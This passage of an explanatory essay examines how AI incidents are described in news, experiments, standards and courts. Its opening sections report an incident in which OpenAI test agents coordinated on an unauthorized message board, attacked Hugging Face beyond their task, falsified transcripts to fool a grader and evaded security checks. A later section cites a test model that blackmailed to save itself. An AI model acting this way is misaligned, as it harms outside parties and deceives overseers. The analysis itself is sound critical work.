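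"Civilization" is a larger claim. Houser (2026) quotes the word in *The Other AIs*, with a link to NBC News, to mock the tone of the coverage. But the word has some basis in what happened, which the singular "a rogue model" leaves out. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and developed conventions for vetoing one another's plans.

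A civilization normally has a history and a variety of members, but the investigation covered less than a week of activity, and about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single model. The agents didn't always coordinate effectively and sometimes came into conflict.

The word "negligence", meaning a failure to take reasonable care, focuses the story on the company. Houser writes of "suspiciously lax" security. The word "failures" in Washenko's (2026) headline, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, also suggests negligence. Showing negligence would require establishing what precautions a careful developer would have taken and whether OpenAI took them.

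According to Greenblatt's short summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. The investigators could describe what the agents did in great detail but could not judge those safeguards, so a reporter who relies on their work will naturally write about the agents.

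### From "no evidence" to "0 did"

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the attack to the general public, opens with a series of large numbers. The notes attached to them are worded more carefully.

| Headline on the website | The website's own note | What Wijk and colleagues reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 "broke out and started coordinating" | It has data on 1,206 agents that were "involved" somehow. | About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board. |
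| 700 "hacked into" the company's computers | Roughly 700 transcripts showed evidence of taking part. | About 700 took part, some perhaps only briefly. |
| 3 "considered warning humans" | It has three quotes from agents asking themselves whether to do so. | An AI search found three to six examples. |
| 0 "did" | METR found no evidence that any agent tried. | The search found no attempts. |

Each transcript records one agent's run, so it's fair to report 700 transcripts as 700 agents. Saying that the agents "hacked" is a bigger change, because an agent could take part by passing on information or by trying something that failed, and neither is quite the same as breaking into a computer.

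Some of the certainty on the website was already in the original report. Wijk and colleagues state in one heading that "~700 attacked Hugging Face", and in another that agents "did not attempt to notify humans". They qualify these claims in the text underneath, but the headings offered a short, strong version, as the press releases on health research did.

The "0 did" figure may be an undercount. The investigators used an AI system to search the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes. A similar search for tampered transcripts missed several cases they knew about. They also estimate that their data covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

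Suppose the search had an 80% chance of finding any given attempt to warn someone. If one agent had tried, there would be a 20% chance of missing it. If five had tried, the chance of missing all five would be about 0.03%, assuming the misses were independent. So the true number may not be zero, but it's very unlikely that many agents tried to warn someone.

The more serious omission is the agents' situation. In some of the examples, the agent couldn't see how to contact anyone. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Without that context, "3 considered warning humans" and "0 did" together suggest that three agents had the chance to warn someone and chose silence. Still, the investigators found that agents in this position didn't look for another way to report the problem, so their situation doesn't completely excuse them.

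The website also states that the attack would have been "multiple felonies" if the agents had been human. The page's code contains a one-line description, of the kind that search engines and social media display, which omits that condition and says the page explains "why 700 AI agents committed a felony".

*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) uses the language of intention even more, with headings including "They sacrificed their own", "Nobody told the humans" and "They tried to cover their tracks".

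The dramatic language in the first heading comes largely from the agents. Some of them ran what the investigators call "self-risking experiments", which could ruin their own chance of passing the test but might help the others. The agents wrote about "permadeath", and one concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Houser objects that the agents sounded like hackers because their makers designed them to reproduce that kind of talk. This is a good reason not to treat their words as evidence of feelings. But the investigators also saw agents crash or end their own runs in these experiments, so the evidence of self-risking isn't limited to what the agents wrote.

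The phrase "cover their tracks" is more misleading. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about tampering with their transcripts always meant to fool the automatic grader, not people. They believed it would read the transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified output, as Basu reports, but the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials, including one that printed the word "SPOOFTEST".

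Even so, the agents were not always open about what they were doing. They frequently reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks, and a few disguised malicious files as routine work. The investigators also caution that they might have missed more sophisticated deception. A heading like "They tried to fool the grader" would have been accurate but would have attracted fewer clicks.

Basu mentions the main limitations, including the narrow scope and the unreliable AI analysis, but only at the very end. Kapoor and Narayanan list placing limitations there as a pitfall.

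### The understated first account

These examples all make the agents sound more deliberate or the evidence more certain. The first public account of the incident instead made the event sound much smaller than it was.

| When | Source | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI's first statement | Two models had broken into Hugging Face while pursuing a narrow testing goal. |
| Early August | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had used unauthorized message boards since May, and had compromised OpenAI's own systems after July 13. |
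| August 26 | Wijk and colleagues | About 1,200 agents had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack. |
| Later | Reuters, quoted in *The Hugging Face Incident* | Agents had also used more than ten websites that nobody had previously disclosed. |

Someone who stopped reading in July would probably have pictured one or two programs acting alone. On August 2, CBS News still blamed "an artificial intelligence model." Readers would have struggled to guess from this that hundreds of agents had worked together, or that similar behavior had been going on for two months.

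OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said that the AI had acted without human direction. The Associated Press reported that the company was still investigating, and Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI's understanding continued to change during their visits. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts and received nearly 1,200 more from an overlapping set on their last visit. OpenAI's first account may therefore have been incomplete simply because the company didn't yet know the rest.

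Some of the missing information is harder to explain that way. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. It isn't clear whether the people who wrote the July statement knew this, but if they did, they left out the fact that would have most changed how readers saw the attack.

OpenAI's longer report in August also drew criticism. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that it mostly confirmed what people already knew and showed little self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture. Mowshowitz takes the danger from AI agents very seriously, but his complaint here is about OpenAI.

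### The case against "rogue"

Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, and the linguist Emily Bender make the best-known argument against this language. In *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), the Japanese version of their essay for *MIT Technology Review*, they argue that talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product. Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), the Turkish version, explains that the language both advertises the software as superhuman and helps the people who built it avoid answering for what they did.

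Houser makes a similar point using Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", an arrangement that passes responsibility along until nobody has it. Houser argues that OpenAI should have said "look at this weapon we made and the crime we did with it", but instead presented the agents as a mysterious creature it had discovered.

The facts strongly support this argument. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards because it trusted the isolated environment. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which pushed agents toward cheating, though the test's designers hadn't intended this. OpenAI also had a warning on July 4, when agents' activity caused an outage in one of its internal systems. The company paused some tests, dealt with the weakness it had found, and approved a restart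 on July 7, and the agents began organizing the next day.

"The model went rogue" mentions none of these decisions. If the company is the subject of the sentence, it's much more natural to ask who approved the restart and why.

Not all coverage followed the pattern that Gebru and Bender describe. The Associated Press wrote in its headline that OpenAI "blamed" its models, which invites some suspicion, and put Cools's criticism near the top of the article. Washenko's headline is about the company's failures. Perrigo links to an earlier *Time* article, "How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model", whose title describes both an alarming model and a company responsible for it.

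Some of the criticism also goes further than the evidence:

- Gebru and Bender write that companies devised this humanlike language to make their software look like an early form of human-level AI. As with "hallucination", language can serve a company without anyone having chosen it for that purpose.
- The introduction to their essay treats the hack as essentially a security lapse. That leaves out the many agents that recognized the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.
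- Houser writes that OpenAI "immediately mythologized" the attack as a "warning shot". That phrase comes from the company's August report, about five weeks after its first statement. Perrigo had already used it in July.
- Houser also calls METR a company "hired" to audit the hack. METR took no payment, though it did use roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

Translations of "rogue" partly lose the word's suggestion of motive. The Japanese version uses an expression that also describes a runaway train, and the Turkish one means "out of control". The Chinese phrase in the headline of an October interview with Gebru, 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), which warns against letting it become an excuse for companies, also means "out of control". The phrase need not imply that a system wanted anything, but it still doesn't identify who was responsible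 for controlling it. Removing the humanlike motive is therefore not enough to answer Gebru's objection.

### The case that the behavior was real

Safety researchers worry that interpreting these incidents as a "security lapse" makes the problem sound easier to fix than it is. The term suggests that better security would be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

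Their best evidence is that the agents did something nobody had asked for, and often recognized this. In the transcripts they sampled, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Yet of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

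The agents occasionally acted on ethical doubts. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hacked account. These exceptions suggest that the models could recognize a limit and act on it, which makes it more worrying that they rarely did.

The set-up also differs from that of the blackmail test. Anthropic built its scenario to provoke bad behavior and closed off the alternatives, whereas OpenAI's agents could have failed their tasks instead. According to OpenAI, the main model was a research model it never intended to release, but the investigators understood that nobody had built it to demonstrate dangerous behavior. About 5% of the agents were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI had switched off some of its protections against hacking for the test.

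One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. "Warning shot" is also a metaphor that can make an attack on a real company sound like a lesson arranged for everyone's benefit. But unlike "negligence", which mainly concerns this incident, it draws attention to the next one.

This reading also has gaps. The investigation didn't examine how training had produced the behavior, and people made the decisions about training. One researcher noted that the models had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain situations. If that is why they helped one another so readily, what looks like loyalty in a rebellion may be a skill they learned from OpenAI's training and used in the wrong situation.

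The investigators weren't completely free to write what they wanted either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and they revised its emphasis and tone partly in response to the company's comments. They admit that some of their decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

The claim that a model acted on its own motives is compatible with the claim that its developer is responsible. *The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a comparison from *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy. According to *Transformer*, if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable, even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully. An employee can have motives of their own and the employer can still be responsible. Whether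 the same rule should cover software is a legal question. Experiments can test whether readers blame a company less when they hear that its model "went rogue".

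## What experiments show about wording and public perception of risk

The case against describing AI in human terms, which the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also makes, rests on a testable hypothesis. The hypothesis is that two people who learn the same facts about an AI system in different words will form different beliefs about how risky it is, how far to trust it, or whom to blame when it fails.

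To test the effect of wording, researchers write two versions of a text with the same facts, show each reader one at random, and compare the readers' answers. Outside AI, small changes of wording can matter. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment about a Mrs. Smith, who starts a fire while reaching for a napkin. Readers blamed her more, and held her liable for more of the cost, when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Experiments on AI have found weaker and less consistent effects.

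### The same articles in two styles

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on 815 people in the United States. Participants completed one survey before reading extracts from three articles and another afterwards. Most read neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy.

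The team edited each set of articles into two versions, one stating that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

A separate group of 97 participants read articles about severe dangers from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. The team added this group to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all.

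The surveys covered five subjects. One was blame: participants read about harms, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant's customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility. The other four were losing control of AI, whether it would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how well safety testing works, and AI's overall effect on society.

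The team reported Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 5 for "no effect" means the results would be five times as likely if wording made no difference as if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible.

In the table below, "little or none" means that the evidence favored no effect, and "unclear" means that it was too weak to decide.

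| Belief | Effect of the danger articles | Effect of humanlike wording, all articles | Effect of humanlike wording, language-model articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's responsibility | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| User's responsibility | Little or none | Little or none | Unclear |
| AI's own responsibility | Unclear | Little or none | Unclear |
| Loss of human control | Unclear | Little or none | Unclear |
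| Replacement of workers (six questions combined) | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Safety testing | Less confidence | Little or none | Little or none |
| Effect on society | More negative | Little or none | Little or none |

The danger articles made people much more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change. The Bayes factor for a change in views on safety testing was about 37. Humanlike wording had little or no immediate effect on 12 of the 13 measures. The combined result was unclear for the other measure, whether people expected AI to match human teachers within 10 to 20 years, but the language-model articles alone gave weak evidence of an effect.

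Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their evidence is strongest on broad questions, such as AI's effect on society, and weaker on blaming the AI itself and losing control of it, where results for the language-model articles were inconclusive. The danger articles didn't clearly change readers' views on blame either, so that check doesn't show that the survey could have detected such a change.

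Participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the questions. This is much less of a problem for the comparison between the two styles, because both groups answered the same questions.

The experiment covered a single session with English speakers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. It can't show what happens to people who hear for years that AI "thinks" and "decides". Most participants had presumably heard such language many times, so a few more pages of it might have had little effect. Hou and colleagues also point out that an effect too small to detect in 815 people could still matter across a population.

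The team also looked for a feedback loop, in which people who read humanlike language start to use it. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and GPT-5.4 counted the humanlike expressions in their descriptions. For the language-model articles, the team found strong evidence that the style made no difference to how many of these expressions participants used.

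People used more humanlike language about AI after reading about its dangers. The team calls the evidence for this strong, but reports a Bayes factor of only 2.67 and elsewhere calls a larger factor, 2.89, weak.

### Who gets the blame

The articles in the main comparison explained how a technology works, but Petersen and Almor wrote a story about a failure, in which a chatbot called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people are hospitalized, and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error", while in the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The researchers asked 122 students to rate the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

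The average responsibility ratings barely differed. The company's average was 72 in the version that made the AI the agent and 69 in the other, while the AI's averages were 50 and 49. But many students picked 0, 50 or 100, so averages were a poor summary. The researchers used a statistical model suited to such uneven data, which also accounted for each student's experience with AI. In that model, making the AI the agent lowered the company's responsibility ratings. It also raised the AI's ratings, but only among students with little experience of AI.

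This is limited evidence that "the AI did it" protects a company. The effects were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the company's average rating moved in the opposite direction. The two stories also differ slightly in their facts. One calls the advice an error, while the other instead mentions that the chatbot relied on the company's data.

Petersen and Almor compared one company with its product, but AI often involves several groups of people. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a portrait that sold at Christie's in 2018 for $432,500. Christie's had promoted it as the work of an algorithm, although an art collective had selected, printed and sold it.

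Some participants read a story in which a human artist used AI as a tool, while others read a similar story in which the AI was itself an artist. The second description led people to assign more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The pattern was the same when they decided who should receive the proceeds of a sale or pay a fine for breaking copyright law.

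In that experiment, humanlike language led participants to assign less responsibility to the person who used the AI and more to the person who made it. This complicates the argument about the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test. Calling them "rogue" might reduce its blame as the user but increase its blame as the developer. Neither experiment shows which effect would be larger.

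Changing the facts about an AI can also change how people assign blame. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), varying how independently the AI acted changed how much participants blamed the AI and its human user, but not how much they blamed the developer. Participants still tended to hold developers responsible even when they saw the AI as a main cause of the harm. An account of an AI acting on its own may therefore shield its developer from blame less than critics fear, at least if the account also mentions the developer.

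### Trust in products

Humanlike language could also make people trust a product too much. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 products and wrote two short pitches for each, one with humanlike language and one without. In the humanlike pitches, a system might "know", "decide" or "choose", or have "neurons". The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, with one pitch of each kind, and picked the product they would trust more or expected to give better results.

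When people chose for their own use, they picked the product with the humanlike pitch 51% of the time, a result consistent with chance. Preferences varied somewhat by product. In the first of two rounds, people preferred the humanlike pitch 57% of the time for systems that made recommendations, but 43% of the time for drones. The preference for plainly described drones disappeared in the second round, which used a different kind of humanlike language. With so many comparisons, a few differences of this size would probably appear by chance.

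The products mattered much more than the wording. In the first round, people chose one shopping assistant, Shoppr, about four times as often as its rival, WardrobEase, which left little room for a change of wording to affect the choice. Many participants commented that they distrusted both products and had chosen the one they thought was less bad. The experiment therefore shows which product people preferred, but not whether humanlike language made them trust AI more in general.

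*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) compared the effects of the two labels. Calling the system "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not make people more lenient toward it when judging blame, or more confident about using it.

Changing the noun can have a larger effect. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) used ten names for automated decision-making systems, including "robot", "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model". In experiments with 397 and 622 people, the name affected how complex a system seemed and how people evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

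These results may be compatible with those of Inie and colleagues. In the first of Langer's experiments, participants knew only the system's name and had to imagine the rest. Someone who reads "robot" may picture a different machine from someone who reads "statistical model". Inie's participants had a short description of what each product did, so they had less to imagine. A name may therefore matter most in a headline, where readers know almost nothing else about the system.

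### The metaphors people choose

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) studied language and trust by asking Americans for their own descriptions of AI. They collected almost 12,000 metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common compared AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine, while only 0.5% compared it to a thief.

The team used a language model to estimate how human each metaphor made AI sound, by testing whether "he" or "she" fit better than "it" in place of "AI". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counted as humanlike. Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34%. The team's measure of warmth rose by 41%, while its measure of competence fell by 8%.

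The warmth scores are only a rough guide to what people meant. The software measured how closely each metaphor resembled lists of warm and cold words. It scored "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as more warm than cold.

People's metaphors for AI helped to predict how much they trusted it. Demographics, the date and people's use of AI tools explained 12% of the differences in trust, and adding the metaphors and their tone raised this to 21%. But Cheng and colleagues didn't assign the metaphors, so the direction of the effect is unknown. Thinking of AI as a friend might make someone trust it, or someone who has had good experiences with a chatbot might start to describe it as a friend. Chatbots also improved and became more widely used over the same period, which could have changed both the metaphors and the trust.

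### How people respond to hallucinations

A company that has to tell customers about hallucinations may worry that those customers will stop trusting the product. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about ChatGPT and similar tools. Of those who used such tools, 49% said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

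Some of the 49% whose trust in the tools was "unchanged" had been skeptical from the start, and only 3% expressed unrestricted trust. Others adjusted their trust to the task. One person trusted the information "100%" when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct.

Some of the participants who lost trust did so during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust," and wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT. These participants' answers reflect their reaction to learning about hallucinations rather than encountering them in daily use.

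Ryser and colleagues suggest that their results are representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds. That claim seems too strong, because they recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. People who already had opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

People's reported trust in AI may also differ from their behavior. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. A person can honestly report losing trust in a chatbot and still use its answers without checking them.

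Warnings can help people tell false answers from true ones. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people a mixture of correct, slightly false and very false answers from GPT-3.5. About half the participants saw a notice that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". They rated the false answers as less accurate than the other participants did, but their ratings of the correct answers didn't differ significantly.

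This is encouraging, because a general warning could easily have made people suspicious of everything. The effect was small, though, and people's ratings depended far more on how false an answer was than on whether they saw the warning. The warning also made people click "dislike" more often but had little effect on how often they clicked "like" or "share".

The false answers were probably easier to spot than many real hallucinations. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 to invent them as part of a game, and one described a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide". The experiment doesn't show whether the warning would help with a subtler error, such as a wrong date in an otherwise accurate answer.

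In *Who's Sorry Now* by Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), 162 people compared chatbot apologies for different kinds of mistake. They generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong. When the chatbot had invented a journal article, however, they took the error seriously but had no clear favorite among a plain apology, a sympathetic one and an explanatory one.

None of these three studies compares the word "hallucination" with "error" or "confabulation". They show how people respond to false answers and to information about those answers, but not whether a different name would change the response.

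### What the news covers and what people fear

Wording may have less influence than the choice of which risks to cover. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that mentioned a negative effect of AI. An article could mention several risks.

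| Risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as human extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

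The ranking doesn't include every kind of risk. GPT-4o sorted the articles' claims into categories, and the researchers dropped the categories it identified unreliably. One dropped category would have included poor performance and safety failures, so the table can't show how much attention hallucinations received. The percentages for the remaining categories are approximate, because GPT-4o put about 15% of the claims in a plainly wrong category in a sample that people had also labeled.

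*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 22,000 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models and health. The overall tone was positive and became more so over the two years to December 2024. Discussions of risk were often limited to cases of poor information. They rarely explained that these models generate new text instead of looking up stored answers, so readers might not learn why a chatbot that gave bad medical advice could do so again.

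Hoes and Gilardi (2025) questioned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but expected an existential disaster to be about as significant as the immediate harms if it happened. Their most pressing concerns were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses.

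The public's priorities therefore broadly match those in the news, with jobs, manipulation and discrimination well ahead of extinction. The match is approximate because a share of articles and a rating of likelihood measure different things. Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through Prolific, so the responses are a less reliable guide to national opinion than a representative poll. Both datasets predate the Hugging Face hack, which may have changed what people worry about.

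Even a perfect match between news coverage and public fear wouldn't show that the coverage caused the fear. Suppose a large employer replaces its call center staff with chatbots. The local newspaper reports the layoffs, and residents begin to worry about their own jobs. They might have worried just as much without the newspaper, because their neighbors were out of work. The fear could also cause the coverage, if editors notice that readers are anxious about jobs and commission more articles about them. And someone who already fears AI may choose to read more of the alarming stories.

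In an experiment, Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others saw headlines about its immediate risks or benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which some critics of "doomsday" coverage had feared.

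This shows that coverage can influence beliefs, but not how much of the public's existing concern came from the news, because the researchers measured the effect soon after people had read the headlines. The quarter-point effect might fade by the next day, or grow if people saw similar headlines every week.

### A different word or a missing fact

These headlines and Hou's danger articles changed what people read about, while Hou's main comparison changed only how the articles described it. Leaving out a test condition is the first kind of change because it alters the facts readers get.

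Suppose a news story calls a model's false answers "hallucinations" instead of "errors". A careful reader who knows both words has no reason to change their estimate of how often the model is wrong, so any change would mean the choice of word had swayed them. But if the story omits that the model had no web search, even that reader may expect too many errors, because they would be reasoning sensibly from incomplete information.

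Inaccurate retellings can still do harm even though experiments found that humanlike wording has little immediate effect, because many retellings change the facts as well as the style. The main problem with the *60 Minutes* story about Bengali, for example, was that it was false, and a plainer sentence with the same error would have been just as misleading.

Hou and colleagues kept the test conditions out of their comparison, and none of the other experiments above varies whether readers learn them. A suitable experiment could use Anthropic's blackmail test. Readers would see one of four invented summaries:

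| | Test condition included | Test condition left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain wording** | In a fictional scenario that left it only two options, the model produced a blackmail threat in 84% of runs. | The model produced a blackmail threat in 84% of runs. |
| **Humanlike wording** | In a fictional scenario that left it only two options, the model resorted to blackmail to save itself in 84% of runs. | The model resorted to blackmail to save itself in 84% of runs. |

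The researchers could then ask readers how often they think the model would threaten someone in ordinary use. Comparing the rows would show the effect of the wording, and comparing the columns that of the missing condition. They could also check whether the two effects interact, since humanlike language might matter more when readers don't know how the test worked.

Including the condition "in a fictional scenario" might not help. Nahar and colleagues tested a warning that also gave readers extra information about a system's limits, and it improved their judgment only slightly. Some people might skip over the condition, just as some readers of health news missed differences in how strongly a claim was worded, so the researchers would also need to ask participants what they remembered about the test.

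## How the terms enter standards, laws and courts

When a chatbot gives a false answer, a standards body may treat it as a risk to manage, a judge as a lawyer's failure to check, and a privacy group as a company's inaccurate record. None of them has to use a researcher's definition, and the definition they choose affects who has to fix the problem. Lawmakers have also had to find words for emergence, reasoning and deception, and those in California kept a test condition that headlines usually leave out.

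### NIST's "confabulation"

NIST issued its guidance on generative AI as a draft in April 2024 and in final form that July. It had settled on the term "confabulation" by May, when Stanford Law School's commentary *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* listed it among the risks NIST identified.

The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". A longer passage extends the term to output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the system's earlier output. The term therefore combines three of the four definitions that Kim and colleagues found in research papers.

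The short definition and the longer passage don't always cover the same cases. If a hospital's software summarizes a patient's notes and adds a correct fact that wasn't in them, that is confabulation only under the longer passage. A hospital that wanted to measure confabulation would have to choose which one to use.

NIST also changed its account of what causes confabulations. In the draft, it attributed them to training language models to predict the next word, and wrote that they weren't an inherent flaw of the models. The final version calls them "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", which makes them sound much closer to inevitable. The same passage links to Kalai and Vempala's proof that calibrated models must hallucinate, but doesn't mention calibration or that a model could decline to answer.

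Both versions record an objection to "hallucination" and "fabrication". According to the draft, some people thought the words implied consciousness and intentional deceit. A footnote in the final version attributes a milder objection to "some commenters", that the words attribute human characteristics to non-human entities. NIST lists anthropomorphizing as a risk in its own right. NIST doesn't claim that "confabulation" avoids the problem, and at least one doctor had already argued that it doesn't.

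In another footnote, NIST reports that "legal confabulations" are pervasive in leading models. It links to *Large Legal Fictions*, a 2024 paper by Matthew Dahl and colleagues that uses the term "hallucinations". NIST changed the term, but the footnote gives no model, question or error rate.

NIST was more careful with model collapse. It wrote that collapse "can occur" when training "over-relies on synthetic data", and linked to an early version of the paper by Shumailov and colleagues. Its description leaves out the benefit of keeping the old data, but is far closer to the evidence than *Scientific American*'s warning about "even small quantities".

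NIST follows the technical literature more than public usage. Its guidance is voluntary, so it mainly affects companies that adopt it. NIST's short definition of confabulation, like some others, requires confidence, so a company using it could report less confabulation after training its model to sound less certain.

### Fake cases and the duty to check

Judges had to deal with false output before NIST named it. In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, filed a document that cited court decisions nobody could find. Steven Schwartz had researched and written it with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading any of the cases.

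In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel called the cited cases "fake" and "bogus" and never used the word "hallucination". He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Castel described this as a "gatekeeping role".

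ChatGPT's false answers weren't enough for a penalty. Because the court had raised the issue of sanctions itself, Castel had to find that the lawyers acted in bad faith, a higher standard than carelessness. He found it in what they did and failed to do:

- LoDuca made no inquiry at all before signing, and later lied about being on vacation to get more time.
- Schwartz looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and didn't tell the court.
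- Both kept relying on the cases after Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find them.

Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's warning. They did not, and he ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

Judge Castel's opinion in Mata v. Avianca records the test conditions better than most news stories about AI errors do. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the plaintiff, first told ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. The answer did so without citing any cases. ChatGPT produced the fake cases after prompts such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases". An outsider could try the same prompts, although the opinion doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT.

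Schwartz had learned about ChatGPT from press reports and family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". When he asked whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". He later told the court this had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT responded "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing". Philosophers meant almost exactly this when they called such output bullshit a year later. But Schwartz had a strong reason to blame the software, and Castel treated his shifting explanations as further evidence of bad faith.

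Later judges adopted the word "hallucination" without making it a legal test. In the federal appeal *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Elrod borrowed another judge's explanation that an AI program hallucinates when it generates facts that "just aren't true", or aren't quite true. This is the broad public sense, which would include a slightly wrong date. The court fined Hersh because she hadn't checked the brief and hadn't been honest about using AI, so the penalty didn't depend on this definition.

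The same court, the Fifth Circuit, had considered a rule that would have required anyone filing a document to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked the text. Thirteen people commented, and many thought the existing rules covered the problem. The court agreed and dropped the proposal.

Courts have since asked more of lawyers:

- In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers. As Steptoe, a law firm, reports, the judges wrote that it isn't enough to confirm that an AI's citations are real and roughly on point. A competent lawyer "must also read and reason".
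- In California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), the judges warned that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer hasn't read and verified. The court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000. According to the ABA Journal, it also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't alerted it to the fake citations.

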